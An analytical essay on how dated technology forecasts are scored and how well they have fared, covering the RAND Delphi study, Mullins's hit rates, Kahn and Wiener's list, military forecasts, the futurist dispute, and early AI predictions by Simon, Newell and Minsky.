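# Dated technology forecasts: their track record and the warning signs of stalled progress

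## How a dated forecast is scored

A dated forecast states that a named event will happen by, in or around a named year. Planners rely on such forecasts, openly or not, because schools, cities and weapon systems take decades to build and stay in use for decades more. An early systematic collection is *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. Gordon and Helmer surveyed six panels of experts in four rounds of questionnaires, asking among other things when more than a hundred developments would happen. From the answers they sketched the world of 1984, with automatic translating machines, widespread personality-control drugs and a permanent base on the Moon.

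To score a dated forecast, someone has to find out whether the event happened and in what year, then apply a rule for how close the predicted date must be. Both steps leave room for choices that can turn a good record into a bad one.

### Three meanings of arrival

"Arrived" can mean that a technology has been demonstrated, sold, or widely adopted. For the video telephone, these three events were decades apart. *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist* (Young, 2020) reports that experimenters made one-way video calls as early as the 1920s. AT&T showed its Picturephone at the 1964 World's Fair and opened the first commercial network in Pittsburgh in 1970.

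AT&T's Picturephone business failed. According to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, company officials had predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s, but Pittsburgh had 33 sets a year after the launch. NYU Poly Archives' *The Picturephone Mod II* reports that sales in Chicago, a larger market, had peaked at 453 by early 1973, and AT&T gave up that year. In *The world's first commercial video conferencing call took place 50 years ago*, Knight (2020) dates the wide use of video calling to smartphones, with the iPhone 4 of 2010 as an early large-scale success. One of the researchers whom Young interviewed put more weight on the sudden need that the pandemic created in 2020.

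Suppose somebody in 1960 had forecast the video telephone for 1970. The forecast would have been six years too late if judged by the 1964 demonstration, exactly right if judged by first sale, and forty or fifty years too early if judged by wide use. But a strict judge might date the first sale to 1964, when AT&T opened pay-per-call booths in three cities, charging $16 to $27 for three minutes.

The same problem arises in real scoring exercises. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) gives the example of flying cars. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true, because developers had built some by then, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by 2010 did not.

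### The scoring window and the date error

Mullins carried out that study at Bryce Space and Technology for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation that wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts. It covers forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including Gordon and Helmer's. The forecast span is the number of years from when a forecast was made to the date it names. A forecast counts as correct if the event happens within 30% of that span on either side of the named date, a range called the scoring window. If a forecast gave its own range of years, Mullins used that range instead.

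In symbols, with *m* for the year in which someone made the forecast, *f* for the year forecast and *a* for the year of arrival:

- forecast span = *f* − *m*
- success if *a* lies between *f* − 0.3(*f* − *m*) and *f* + 0.3(*f* − *m*)
- signed date error = *a* − *f*

A forecast made in 1964 for 1984 spans 20 years. Its window extends 30% of that span, or 6 years, on either side of 1984, from 1978 to 1990. If the technology arrives in 1995, the forecast fails with a signed date error of +11 years. If it arrives in 1979, the forecast succeeds with an error of −5 years. A positive error means the forecaster was too optimistic about the date. The hit rate is the share of judged forecasts that came true within their windows.

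Several of Gordon and Helmer's forecasts were made in 1964 for 1984, and two of them show how large the errors can be. One was about communications technology, and Mullins dated its arrival to 2009, an error of +25 years. Another said that soldiers would carry a lightweight rocket-type weapon by 1984. The bazooka, which seems to fit that description, dates from 1942, so the error is −42 years and the weapon arrived 22 years before the forecast was made. In such cases the researchers suspected that they were misreading what the experts had meant, which seems likely.

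Under this rule, a forecast fails if the technology arrives before the window opens, even if the forecast used the word "by". Mullins's guidelines treat "by 1970" as "in 1970" and apply the window around that year. The imaginary forecast of a video telephone for 1970 has a window of 1967 to 1973. It passes if scored on the first sale in 1970 but fails if scored on the 1964 demonstration, although most readers would say that a demonstration in 1964 satisfies "by 1970".

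The window also widens with the span. Mullins's own figures make it possible to say by how much, and how far that helps a forecaster who knows nothing:

| Forecast span | Margin on each side | Width of window, counting the forecast year | Chance that a random guess succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3 years | 7 years | 12% |
| 20 years | 6 years | 13 years | 22% |
| 36 years | 10.8 years | 22.6 years | 38% |

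The chance in the last column is the width of the window divided by 59, assuming that the event was equally likely to fall in any one of 59 years. Mullins got 59 by adding the longest span in the sample (36 years) to the largest date error kept in it (23 years).

A margin that grows with the forecast's span allows for the greater uncertainty of distant forecasts. A fixed three-year margin would fail nearly all forecasts that look a generation ahead. But people who plan around a date care about the error in years, and under the 30% margin a technology that arrives five years late counts as a miss for a ten-year forecast and a hit for a twenty-year one. Equal hit rates at ten and thirty years would therefore not show that forecasters are equally accurate at both distances. Mullins concedes that the 30% is a subjective choice, and reran the tests with margins from zero to 100% of the span. Across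 that range, the random guesser's success rate, averaged over all spans, rises from 1.6% to 60%, so a hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing the margin.

### Technologies that never arrive

Gordon and Helmer's experts expected a permanent Moon base by 1984, but none exists. The forecast therefore counts as a failure in a hit rate. It has no signed date error, though, because there is no arrival year to subtract 1984 from. As of 2026, we know only that the error will be at least +42 years.

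An average of date errors can help show whether forecasters tend to be early or late, but it can include only events that happened. It therefore leaves out the worst optimistic misses, which are forecasts of events that still haven't happened. Pessimistic misses aren't left out in this way, because an event that came earlier than forecast always has a date. The omission can make forecasters look realistic, or even too cautious.

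The gap in Mullins's data is large. Of the 423 forecasts in the statistical sample, 236 had a date of arrival. Among the 58 that came from expert opinion, nearly all of them Gordon and Helmer's, only 19 did, and those 19 events came about six years *earlier* than forecast on average. Taken alone, that figure would suggest a panel of pessimists. The other 39 forecasts, two thirds of the total, do not enter into it. (Mullins had also removed twelve extreme cases from the full set beforehand, nine of them too early and three too late, so that step did not cause the tilt.)

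A median works better than a mean because it only requires putting the outcomes in order, and "never" can go last. Gordon and Helmer used medians for a similar purpose, since some of their experts answered "never" when asked for a date. The median answer for a military force on the Moon was "never". For the 58 expert forecasts, the median outcome would be "no arrival on record", which is very different from six years early.

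A verdict of "never" also depends on when the judge makes it. *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, written some time after 2000, dismissed services that combine voice and picture as a niche product at best. A judge of that period, scoring a forecast of wide use of the video telephone, would have recorded no date of arrival and no error. A judge in 2020 would have recorded an error of +40 years or more for the same forecast, which would have sharply raised the average error for the whole set.

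### Why old forecasts are hard to judge

The rules so far assume that a judge can tell whether the event happened, which is often doubtful. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies of long-range accuracy on behalf of Open Philanthropy. He found few, commissioned the one by Mullins, and concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from any of them.

Much of the difficulty in scoring a forecast comes from its wording. Muehlhauser's example of a precise forecast is one from 1972 that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It specifies a quantity, a threshold and a year. He contrasts it with a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Computer networks grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which this forecast came true depends on whether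 "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. This is the same problem as the three meanings of arrival, and nobody can now ask the panel which meaning it intended.

Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check for lack of data. One forecast from 1967 was for the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. The researchers found two sources, but their figures differed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Other forecasts in the set concerned Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, which no longer exist. Of the 761 forecasts that Mullins thought clear enough to assess, the team could verify 435. A hit rate covers only forecasts that are clear enough to assess and can be checked against data, and the rest might have scored differently.

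Forecasters also seldom said how sure they were. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, that is a poor result for someone who claimed 90% confidence in each, but a good one for someone who claimed 50%. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happened. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. Measuring calibration requires stated probabilities and many forecasts. Gordon and Helmer's panel on war put the chance of another major war within ten years at 10%, and no single outcome could have shown whether 10% was the right figure. Most old forecasts use words instead of numbers. Mullins's guidelines treat "will", "likely" and "probably" alike as a claim that the event will happen, and discard "may" and "could", which allows scorers to calculate a hit rate but not to measure calibration.

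The conversion can distort even a forecast that began with probabilities. For "reliable weather forecasts", each of Gordon and Helmer's experts spread probabilities over a series of time periods, and Gordon and Helmer calculated the year by which each expert thought the event was as likely as not to have happened. The median of those years was 1975, and the middle half ran from 1972 to 1988. In the list of forecasts attached to Mullins's study, this appears as a claim that reliable weather forecasts "will be in use between 1972 and 1988". But the original range measured how far the experts disagreed, and no expert had to believe that the event would fall inside it. Mullins's rule for ranges measures the date error from the midpoint, 1980, which is five years later than the panel's median.

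A score also needs a baseline for comparison. Anyone can build up a good record by forecasting that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years, or look perfectly calibrated by giving 50% to the toss of a fair coin. A poll of educated non-specialists taken at the time, or a straight line drawn through the earlier data, would be a useful baseline, but old exercises rarely left either behind. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided the problem in his tournaments of political forecasts by giving each question a fixed set of answers, so that random choice had a known success rate, such as one in two or one in three. An open question about when something will be invented has no such set. Muehlhauser does not find Mullins's random guesser a convincing substitute, and the 59-year period behind it looks arbitrary. A longer period would make guessing look worse and every real forecaster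 look better.

Most of the old forecasting exercises included no plan to check the results, so it is unclear how hard the forecasters tried to be accurate. Some that did plan a check lacked a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. Nobody assigned forecasting methods at random, so a difference in hit rates between methods may have another cause. In Mullins's sample, every forecast classed as qualitative trend analysis came from a single NASA document, so the effect of the method cannot be separated from that of the agency, the subject or the year. Muehlhauser also questions how relevant the results are to grantmakers, because the forecasts they need may differ in kind from those that anyone has scored.

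Scoring can still be worthwhile despite these difficulties, because some vague forecasts are true, or false, on every reasonable reading. But the difficulties are serious for forecasts about artificial intelligence, because much of the debate uses terms with no date or threshold. An AI winter is a period of several years in which funding for and interest in AI fell sharply. A fast takeoff is a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research and capabilities leap within months or a few years. In a slow-progress scenario, AI improves or spreads over decades because of technical, economic or social limits. One possible reason is that growth that looked exponential flattens out near a ceiling, a pattern known as an S-curve. Before anyone can score a forecast of any of these, someone has to specify how far funding must fall to count as a winter, or how large a leap in how many months counts as a takeoff,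 and by what year it must happen.

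## What studies of old forecasts found

Mullins could check 435 long-range forecasts against events, and 152 of them (35%) came true within their scoring windows. Mullins estimated that random guessing would have scored 21%. The forecasts covered technology, population, the economy, energy, natural resources and the environment. The 128 about technology did about as well as the others, at 37%. Population forecasts did best (41%) and economic forecasts did worst (18%).

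### Methods of forecasting

Hit rates differed more between methods than between subjects:

| Method | What the forecaster does | Forecasts judged | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | Extends a measured series of numbers | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | Extends a trend by judgement | 37 | 41% |
| Models | Runs equations for, say, population or trade | 109 | 38% |
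| Gaming and scenarios | Works through imagined courses of events | 133 | 30% |
| Expert sourcing | Asks specialists for their opinions | 61 | 16% |

The table omits two methods that together account for only fifteen forecasts. Mullins concluded that extending a trend, with or without numbers, works better than asking experts. If quantitative trend analysis and expert sourcing were equally good, a gap this large would occur in about one in ten thousand samples. Quantitative trend analysis also did better than scenarios, but Mullins found no statistically significant difference between it and models or qualitative trend analysis.

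The comparison has a serious weakness, because 60 of the 61 expert forecasts come from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 report. The other, from a 2000 report by the US National Intelligence Council, failed. The 16% is therefore almost entirely the record of a single exercise. It may be low because experts forecast badly, or because Gordon and Helmer asked about unusually speculative things, such as Moon bases and personality-control drugs, but we can't tell which from the data.

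The quantitative forecasts come from three documents, and their accuracy varied by document. NASA's *Outlook for Space* had a hit rate of 68%, a United Nations study of urban growth had 43%, and a study of world agriculture by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had 20%, though on only ten forecasts. This spread within one method is wider than the gap between quantitative trends and expert opinion. The significance tests treat every forecast as an independent trial, but sixty forecasts from one set of panels in one year share many assumptions, so they provide less evidence than sixty independent ones would.

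Mullins also states that every method beats random guessing, but the tests don't show this. They checked only whether a method was worse than guessing, so passing doesn't mean that it was better. Expert sourcing passed with a success rate of 17%, against 21% for guessing, after Mullins had removed three failed expert forecasts as outliers. An appendix table includes those three and counts one fewer success. In that table, the experts do significantly worse than guessing by the conventional threshold (p = 0.04).

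An earlier study from the same company was more favorable to experts. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, including Mullins, graded technology forecasts, about 300 by Mullins's count, for a US Department of Defense project. They too found quantitative methods the most accurate. But expert sourcing had produced the most forecasts that eventually came true, so they concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. In Mullins's later data, however, only 19 of 58 expert forecasts had come true at any date, compared with 52 of 78 from quantitative trend analysis. Since the two studies share a scoring rule and an author, the most likely reason for the disagreement is that nearly all the experts in the later study come from the 1964 report.

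### Accuracy at longer spans

Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell as forecasters looked further ahead. Their success rate was 38 to 39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones, according to Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). Mullins found no such decline, with hit rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% at more than 20.

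However, forecasts over longer spans have wider windows, so they are easier to get right by guessing. A random guesser would succeed on average 12% of the time at ten years, about 17% at 11 to 20 years and about 31% at 21 to 36 years. The ten-year forecasts therefore succeeded nearly three times as often as guesses would have, and the longest ones only slightly more often. This difference is not visible with the single baseline of 21%, which averages over spans from one to 36 years even though no forecast in the sample was shorter than ten.

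These ratios are rough, because the chances depend on an arbitrary period of 59 years and some forecasts came with date ranges of their own. Still, they suggest that accuracy also declined with distance in Mullins's sample. They also suggest that the 14% in the earlier study was no better than guessing. Fye and colleagues had discarded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, so their long-range group covered roughly the spans at which a guess succeeds 17% of the time.

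Some long-range forecasts in world politics have held up better. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) analysed the probabilities that specialists and generalists had given in 1988 and 1997 for events happening within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting shifts in national borders. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the same researchers write that their results undercut the common beliefs that specialists struggle to beat well-informed generalists and that accuracy falls the further ahead people look.

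The study covered subjects chosen to give long-range forecasting a fair chance of success. Borders and the list of nuclear powers rarely change, so a forecaster who expects little change will usually be right, even over 25 years. Someone who puts a date on an invention is predicting a change, and can't rely on things staying the same. The study is good evidence that people can forecast slow processes a long way ahead, but it offers much less support for dated forecasts of new technology.

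### Early and late errors

Fye et al. and Mullins both reported that forecasters were as likely to name a date that was too early as one that was too late. Mullins's figures support this for events that happened. Across all methods, the average signed date error was about −1 year, so events arrived slightly sooner than forecast.

But the finding that date errors fall equally on the early and late sides leaves out more than two thirds of the failed forecasts. Of the 271 failures in Mullins's statistical sample, 187 have no date of arrival, so they have no date error.

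Not all 187 can be counted as technologies that forecasters expected too soon. Under Mullins's rules, the researchers were not to look for a date if a forecast said that some condition would persist and it did not. A forecast of growth can also fail because the quantity shrank. But the 187 also include events like the Moon base, and counting those would shift the balance towards optimism. "Equally common" fairly describes the events that happened, but the data do not support it for forecasts in general.

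### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist and co-founder of the Hudson Institute, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000* in 1967. The book, which became one of the best-known works of professional futurism, lists one hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely" in the last third of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of technologists and futurists grade the list.

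Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes how eight panellists independently graded the forecasts on a five-point scale. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good prediction that had come true, a 3 "not yet", a 4 wrong, and a 5 "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45% qualified.

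Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computers and communication were correct, and no other field got above 50%. The panel's highest-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, "pervasive business use of computers" and satellite broadcasts straight to the home. Human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were near the bottom. According to Kott and Perconti, Albright's explanation is that computing and communications already showed sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost in 1967, which made accurate long-term forecasts possible. The wording may also have helped. "Pervasive business use of computers" names no level of performance, so a panel in 2002 could hardly have marked it wrong. Kahn and Wiener's forecast of an "inexpensive and reasonably effective" ground-based missile defence, one of the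 lowest-rated, made claims about both price and performance.

Mullins graded 32 forecasts from the same book and found that 12 (38%) succeeded. Mullins used a different selection of forecasts, which included population and the labour force, and a different rule for grading them. An innovation that arrived in 1975 satisfies "before the year 2000" but falls outside Mullins's window of about 1990 to 2010.

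Unlike most forecasters of their time, Kahn and Wiener left a clue about how confident they were. They wrote that for each of their hundred innovations one could find a responsible opinion that it was highly likely before 2000, and that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to come true, or only that they thought each of those 90 to 95 had a good chance, perhaps 65 to 90%.

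Muehlhauser settles on the stronger reading because the book has a second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener called those even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have given every item on the first list a probability above 83%. If about 45% of the items on the first list then happened, Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. For comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of their answers to general-knowledge questions are typically right 70 to 80% of the time.

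The inference treats two loose phrases as careful statements of probability. Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, which is hard to reconcile with a list of a hundred innovations and a deadline. But they were too confident on either reading, since even on the milder one they expected at least 65%.

### Military technology

Kott and Perconti reached the most favourable verdict of any of these studies. They took 81 statements about the year 2020 from five sources of the 1990s: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by a defence analyst, the findings of a US Army project and a military adventure novel. Ten senior Army technologists with doctorates graded the statements in the fields they knew, producing 637 assessments. Scores ran from 0 for "not true at all" through 0.5 for "half true" to 1 for full marks.

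The average score was 0.76, and 66 of the 81 statements scored at least 0.5. As in Albright's study, the subject made a large difference:

| Category | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons against targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
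| Weapons against targets in sight | 0.50 |

The three categories that deal with information averaged 0.87, and the four that deal with physical effects averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti found the difference statistically significant whether or not they counted half-true statements as valid, though the result was weaker when they didn't. With half-true statements counted, 36 of 38 information forecasts and 30 of 43 physical ones were valid (p = 0.0044). Without them, 32 information forecasts and 27 physical ones were valid (p = 0.035).

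Kott and Perconti contrast their 0.76 with the 14% that Fye and colleagues found, and argue that long-term technology forecasts can be accurate enough to guide research spending. Much of the difference comes from the scoring. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if anyone in the world had a fully tested system, had sold one, or had put one into use, even experimentally. This is close to counting the video telephone as available once it was demonstrated, instead of once it was widely used. Unlike the 30% rule, their scoring also did not penalize forecasts when the technology arrived early.

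They left out statements too vague to assess, which probably raised the average. But they also removed caveats, so that "it is possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available", which made the forecasts harder to get right. Some of the forecasters contradicted one another. The defence analyst said that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, while the novelist and the magazine predicted that combat aircraft would shoot each other down with them, so at least one of those forecasts had to be wrong.

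Where the assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view rather than the average, and gave extra weight to the assessors they thought knew the subject best. Kott was the chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Perconti its director, so Army technologists were grading progress in their own line of work, two years before the forecasts' target date. This need not have distorted the gap between information and physical systems, because the same people graded both under the same rules, so the gap is better evidence than the overall score.

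### The dispute over futurists

Two people tested the forecasts of writers known for predicting the future, and they came to opposite conclusions.

*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) examines old predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky, who was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and sceptics had replied that nobody can foresee such things. He wanted forecasters who had thought about the future but were not famous for having been right about it, so he chose the writers known as the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction and commissioned the firm Arb Research to grade their predictions. Arb ignored the fiction and searched 475 files of essays, interviews and non-fiction books, about a third of what the three had published outside fiction.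 The results below cover predictions that looked 30 years or more ahead, and the hit rates leave out ambiguous cases.

| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Hit rate, all | Hit rate, technology only | Hit rate, difficult only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% | 6% |

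Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov. In 1964, Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be in preparation, and that people would use their telephone screens to study documents and read books. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke's hit rate was similar, but many of his correct predictions amounted to saying that progress would be unexciting. Karnofsky thought Heinlein's record was bad, and some of Heinlein's hits were hardly predictions, such as that nobody would invent time travel. Karnofsky judged that the three together had done about as well as a reasonably thoughtful person would at any unfamiliar task.

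Luu, who published his grades on his own website, started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that they all had poor records. He gave the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7%. He couldn't give several others a percentage because their predictions were too vague or too far in the future. He then added some people he remembered as good predictors, and acknowledged that choosing from memory could bias the comparison. One of them, the programmer Steve Yegge, scored 50%.

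Luu found 7% of Kurzweil's predictions correct, while Kurzweil himself has claimed 86%, a figure others have repeated. The 86% comes from a tally of 147 predictions since the 1990s, which counted 115 as correct and 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. Luu graded a Wikipedia list that one article had cited in support of the 86%.

Volunteers have graded Kurzweil's 1999 predictions too, and Karnofsky summarises the results. A 2013 project found about as many true or weakly true predictions for 2009 as false or weakly false ones. A 2020 follow-up found that 52% of the predictions for 2019 were plainly false, and that false and weakly false predictions together outnumbered true and weakly true ones by almost three to one. So about half of his ten-year forecasts and about a quarter of his twenty-year forecasts were at least weakly true.

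Kurzweil's grades therefore range from 7% to 86%. The graders used different lists of predictions and different standards for what counts as correct. A strict judge would count predictions rated "weakly true" or "off by a year or two" as failures.

Arb's figures also depend on such choices. If ambiguous predictions counted as misses, Asimov's score would fall from 44% to 35%, Clarke's from 47% to 40% and Heinlein's from 32% to 28%. Asimov's 73% on technology comes from 11 hits and 4 misses, and excludes 8 ambiguous cases. Counting those as misses would lower it to 48%. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. Kurzweil gave years for his, so he could be wrong about the timing even when he was right about the technology. Dates may not have mattered much for the novelists, though. On the few dated technology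 predictions that counted as difficult, the three together had 11 hits, 7 misses and 7 ambiguous results.

The choice of forecaster does affect the score when the grading rule stays the same. Arb graded all three novelists alike, and on difficult predictions Clarke scored 58% while Heinlein got one right out of 17. The ways Luu and Karnofsky chose forecasters may also have biased their results differently. Neither chose people for their accuracy, but Luu's futurists may have become famous by making bold claims, whereas Karnofsky's novelists were famous for their fiction.

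Difficulty is the hardest part to adjust for. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, but notes that he mostly made very conservative predictions, often by betting against people who had made rash ones. That strategy raises a raw hit rate. Arb tried to correct for difficulty by scoring each prediction from 1 (already generally known) to 5 ("prescient"). But the scorers knew how things had turned out, and people seldom call a failed prediction prescient. That may be one reason why Clarke did better on difficult predictions than on the whole set. It can't have been a strong effect everywhere, since Heinlein's difficult predictions were nearly all wrong.

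Luu's percentages also have weaknesses. He stopped partway through Kaku's book, and he reports that Kaku's 3% would become 6% if one half-credit were counted as a full credit. That implies a sample of about 17 predictions, with one partial success.

Nobody has graded the same predictions under both Luu's rules and Arb's, so we can't tell how many points of the gap come from each cause. Some of the disagreement arises because Karnofsky and Luu had different purposes. Karnofsky admits that he has no benchmark for "fine", and he calls Kurzweil's record something between mediocre and fine even after citing the three-to-one result. For his purpose, a 50% hit rate on non-obvious predictions would be plenty, because it would mean that people should take such predictions seriously. Luu wanted to know which methods of prediction to trust, so he looked at the reasoning as well as the outcome.

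The forecasters' reasoning was often bad. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year every year. According to Luu, the true rate was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and growth since 1950 had been roughly steady or slowing. Dixon's correct forecast that people would back up their files online counts as a full success in a hit rate, but he reasoned that a backup would otherwise take thousands of floppy disks. Larger portable disks were already common when he wrote.

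### Results that recur

Accuracy varied by field in every study that compared fields. Albright found that forecasts about computing and communications were far more accurate than the rest. Kott and Perconti found the same for military information systems, and Fye and colleagues found it for computers and robotics. Mullins, who did not separate computing from other technology, found only that economic forecasts were worse than the others, and over half of those economic forecasts came from scenarios, one of the weaker methods. It is uncertain why computing forecasts did better. Albright's explanation, steady trends, is plausible, but Kott and Perconti call the reasons "far from obvious", and Fye and colleagues could not explain the pattern from their data. Kurzweil's record is a reason not to rely on this advantage, since he expected very fast growth in computer performance and often got the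 pace wrong.

Forecasters also seem to have been overconfident, although few gave numbers that would allow a test. The best evidence is the 90 to 95% confidence that Kahn and Wiener stated. Karnofsky, who defends the futurists, agrees that past forecasters were overconfident, but he distinguishes this from being unable to make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true. A hit rate of 40 to 50% is compatible with his view.

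It is less clear whether forecasters tend to name dates that are too early. More than half of Kahn and Wiener's innovations had not appeared by 2000, and Kurzweil's predictions were mostly too aggressive. Fye and colleagues found no bias, and neither did Mullins, but both measured it only on events that had happened, which excludes the most optimistic forecasts, those of events that never came. Grading a list of things that should exist "by 2000" hides pessimism instead, because an innovation that arrives decades early counts as a success, so every miss is a case of optimism. Such lists also don't show which technologies forecasters failed to include. Kott and Perconti consider this the most serious gap in their own study and in the literature, since a country that fails to foresee an important weapon may suffer as much as one that waits for a weapon that never comes.

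## The record of forecasts about AI

The best-known forecasts about AI date from the 1950s and 1960s and named years that were decades too early. But since 2021, AI systems have passed several tests years before experts expected them to.

### Simon and Newell's ten-year forecasts

In a talk to the Operations Research Society of America in November 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, made four forecasts for the next ten years. They predicted that a digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing; that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem; that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value; and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs. Simon gave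 the talk, but *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) credits the content to both of them. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts.

| Forecast for 1967 | Arrival | Signed date error |
|---|---|---|
| World chess champion | 1997 | +30 years |
| Important new theorem | 1996 or 2026, depending on the judge | +29 or +59 years |
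| Music that critics value | No agreed date | Unknown |
| Most psychological theories as programs | Has not happened | At least +59 years |

The chess forecast is the easiest to score. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, but under Mullins's 30% rule the forecast would have counted as correct only if a computer had done this by 1970.

The theorem is harder to date. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory solved the Robbins problem, an algebra question open since the 1930s. A stricter judge might wait for a result that more mathematicians cared about. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) lists one such result among the year's events, an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry. But people had posed both questions, so a judge who insists that the computer "discover"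 the theorem might accept neither.

Simon and Newell's music forecast did not specify how many critics had to approve of a computer's music, or how strongly. According to the talk, a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music that one competent judge found aesthetically interesting, so the forecast required only more critics and more enthusiasm.

The version of the psychology forecast that Conversable Economist reprints breaks off after "qualitative statements". That wording would make the forecast almost certain to come true, since most psychological theories are qualitative statements. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote the full sentence, in which the statements have to be about the characteristics of computer programs. They add that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the speech.

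Simon never retracted his forecasts. In e-mails written a year after Deep Blue's victory (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. That verdict is defensible only if a forecast that gets the direction right is not marked down for missing its date.

The chess forecast was wrong about what a computer champion would mean, as well as about when one would arrive. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, cites a history of the field according to which early researchers believed that great chess playing contained the core of human intellect. They would therefore have taken a computer champion as a sign that the larger problem was nearly solved. The computer that eventually became champion could do little besides play chess.

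### Simon's twenty years and Minsky's eight

Simon also famously forecast that machines would be able "within twenty years" to do any work that a man can do. Many accounts date the forecast to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. Muehlhauser also thinks that people exaggerate the forecast. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in work on rough ground, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service.

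This defence only partly works. People can have a comparative advantage even if machines do every job better, as long as the machines' lead is smaller in some jobs than in others. Simon's remarks therefore soften his forecast about employment, but not his claim about what machines would be technically able to do, which had proved false by 1980.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in 1961 that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. Mullins's guidelines would exclude this statement because of the word "may". Minsky made a stronger claim in 1967, when he wrote that he was convinced the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that forecast came due between 1992 and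 1997, and it failed.

The most extreme quotation is probably unreliable. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. A colleague who had spent time with Darrach said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Muehlhauser also found clear errors in the article, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and giving an absurd account of what the Stanford robot Shakey could do.

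Minsky's denial also has a weakness. He later said that around 1970 he had agreed with John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could find no record of Minsky endorsing that view before 1981, so later events may have coloured his memory. The three-to-eight-year figure is not reliable evidence of what Minsky believed, but the 1967 statement is his own and shows that he was optimistic.

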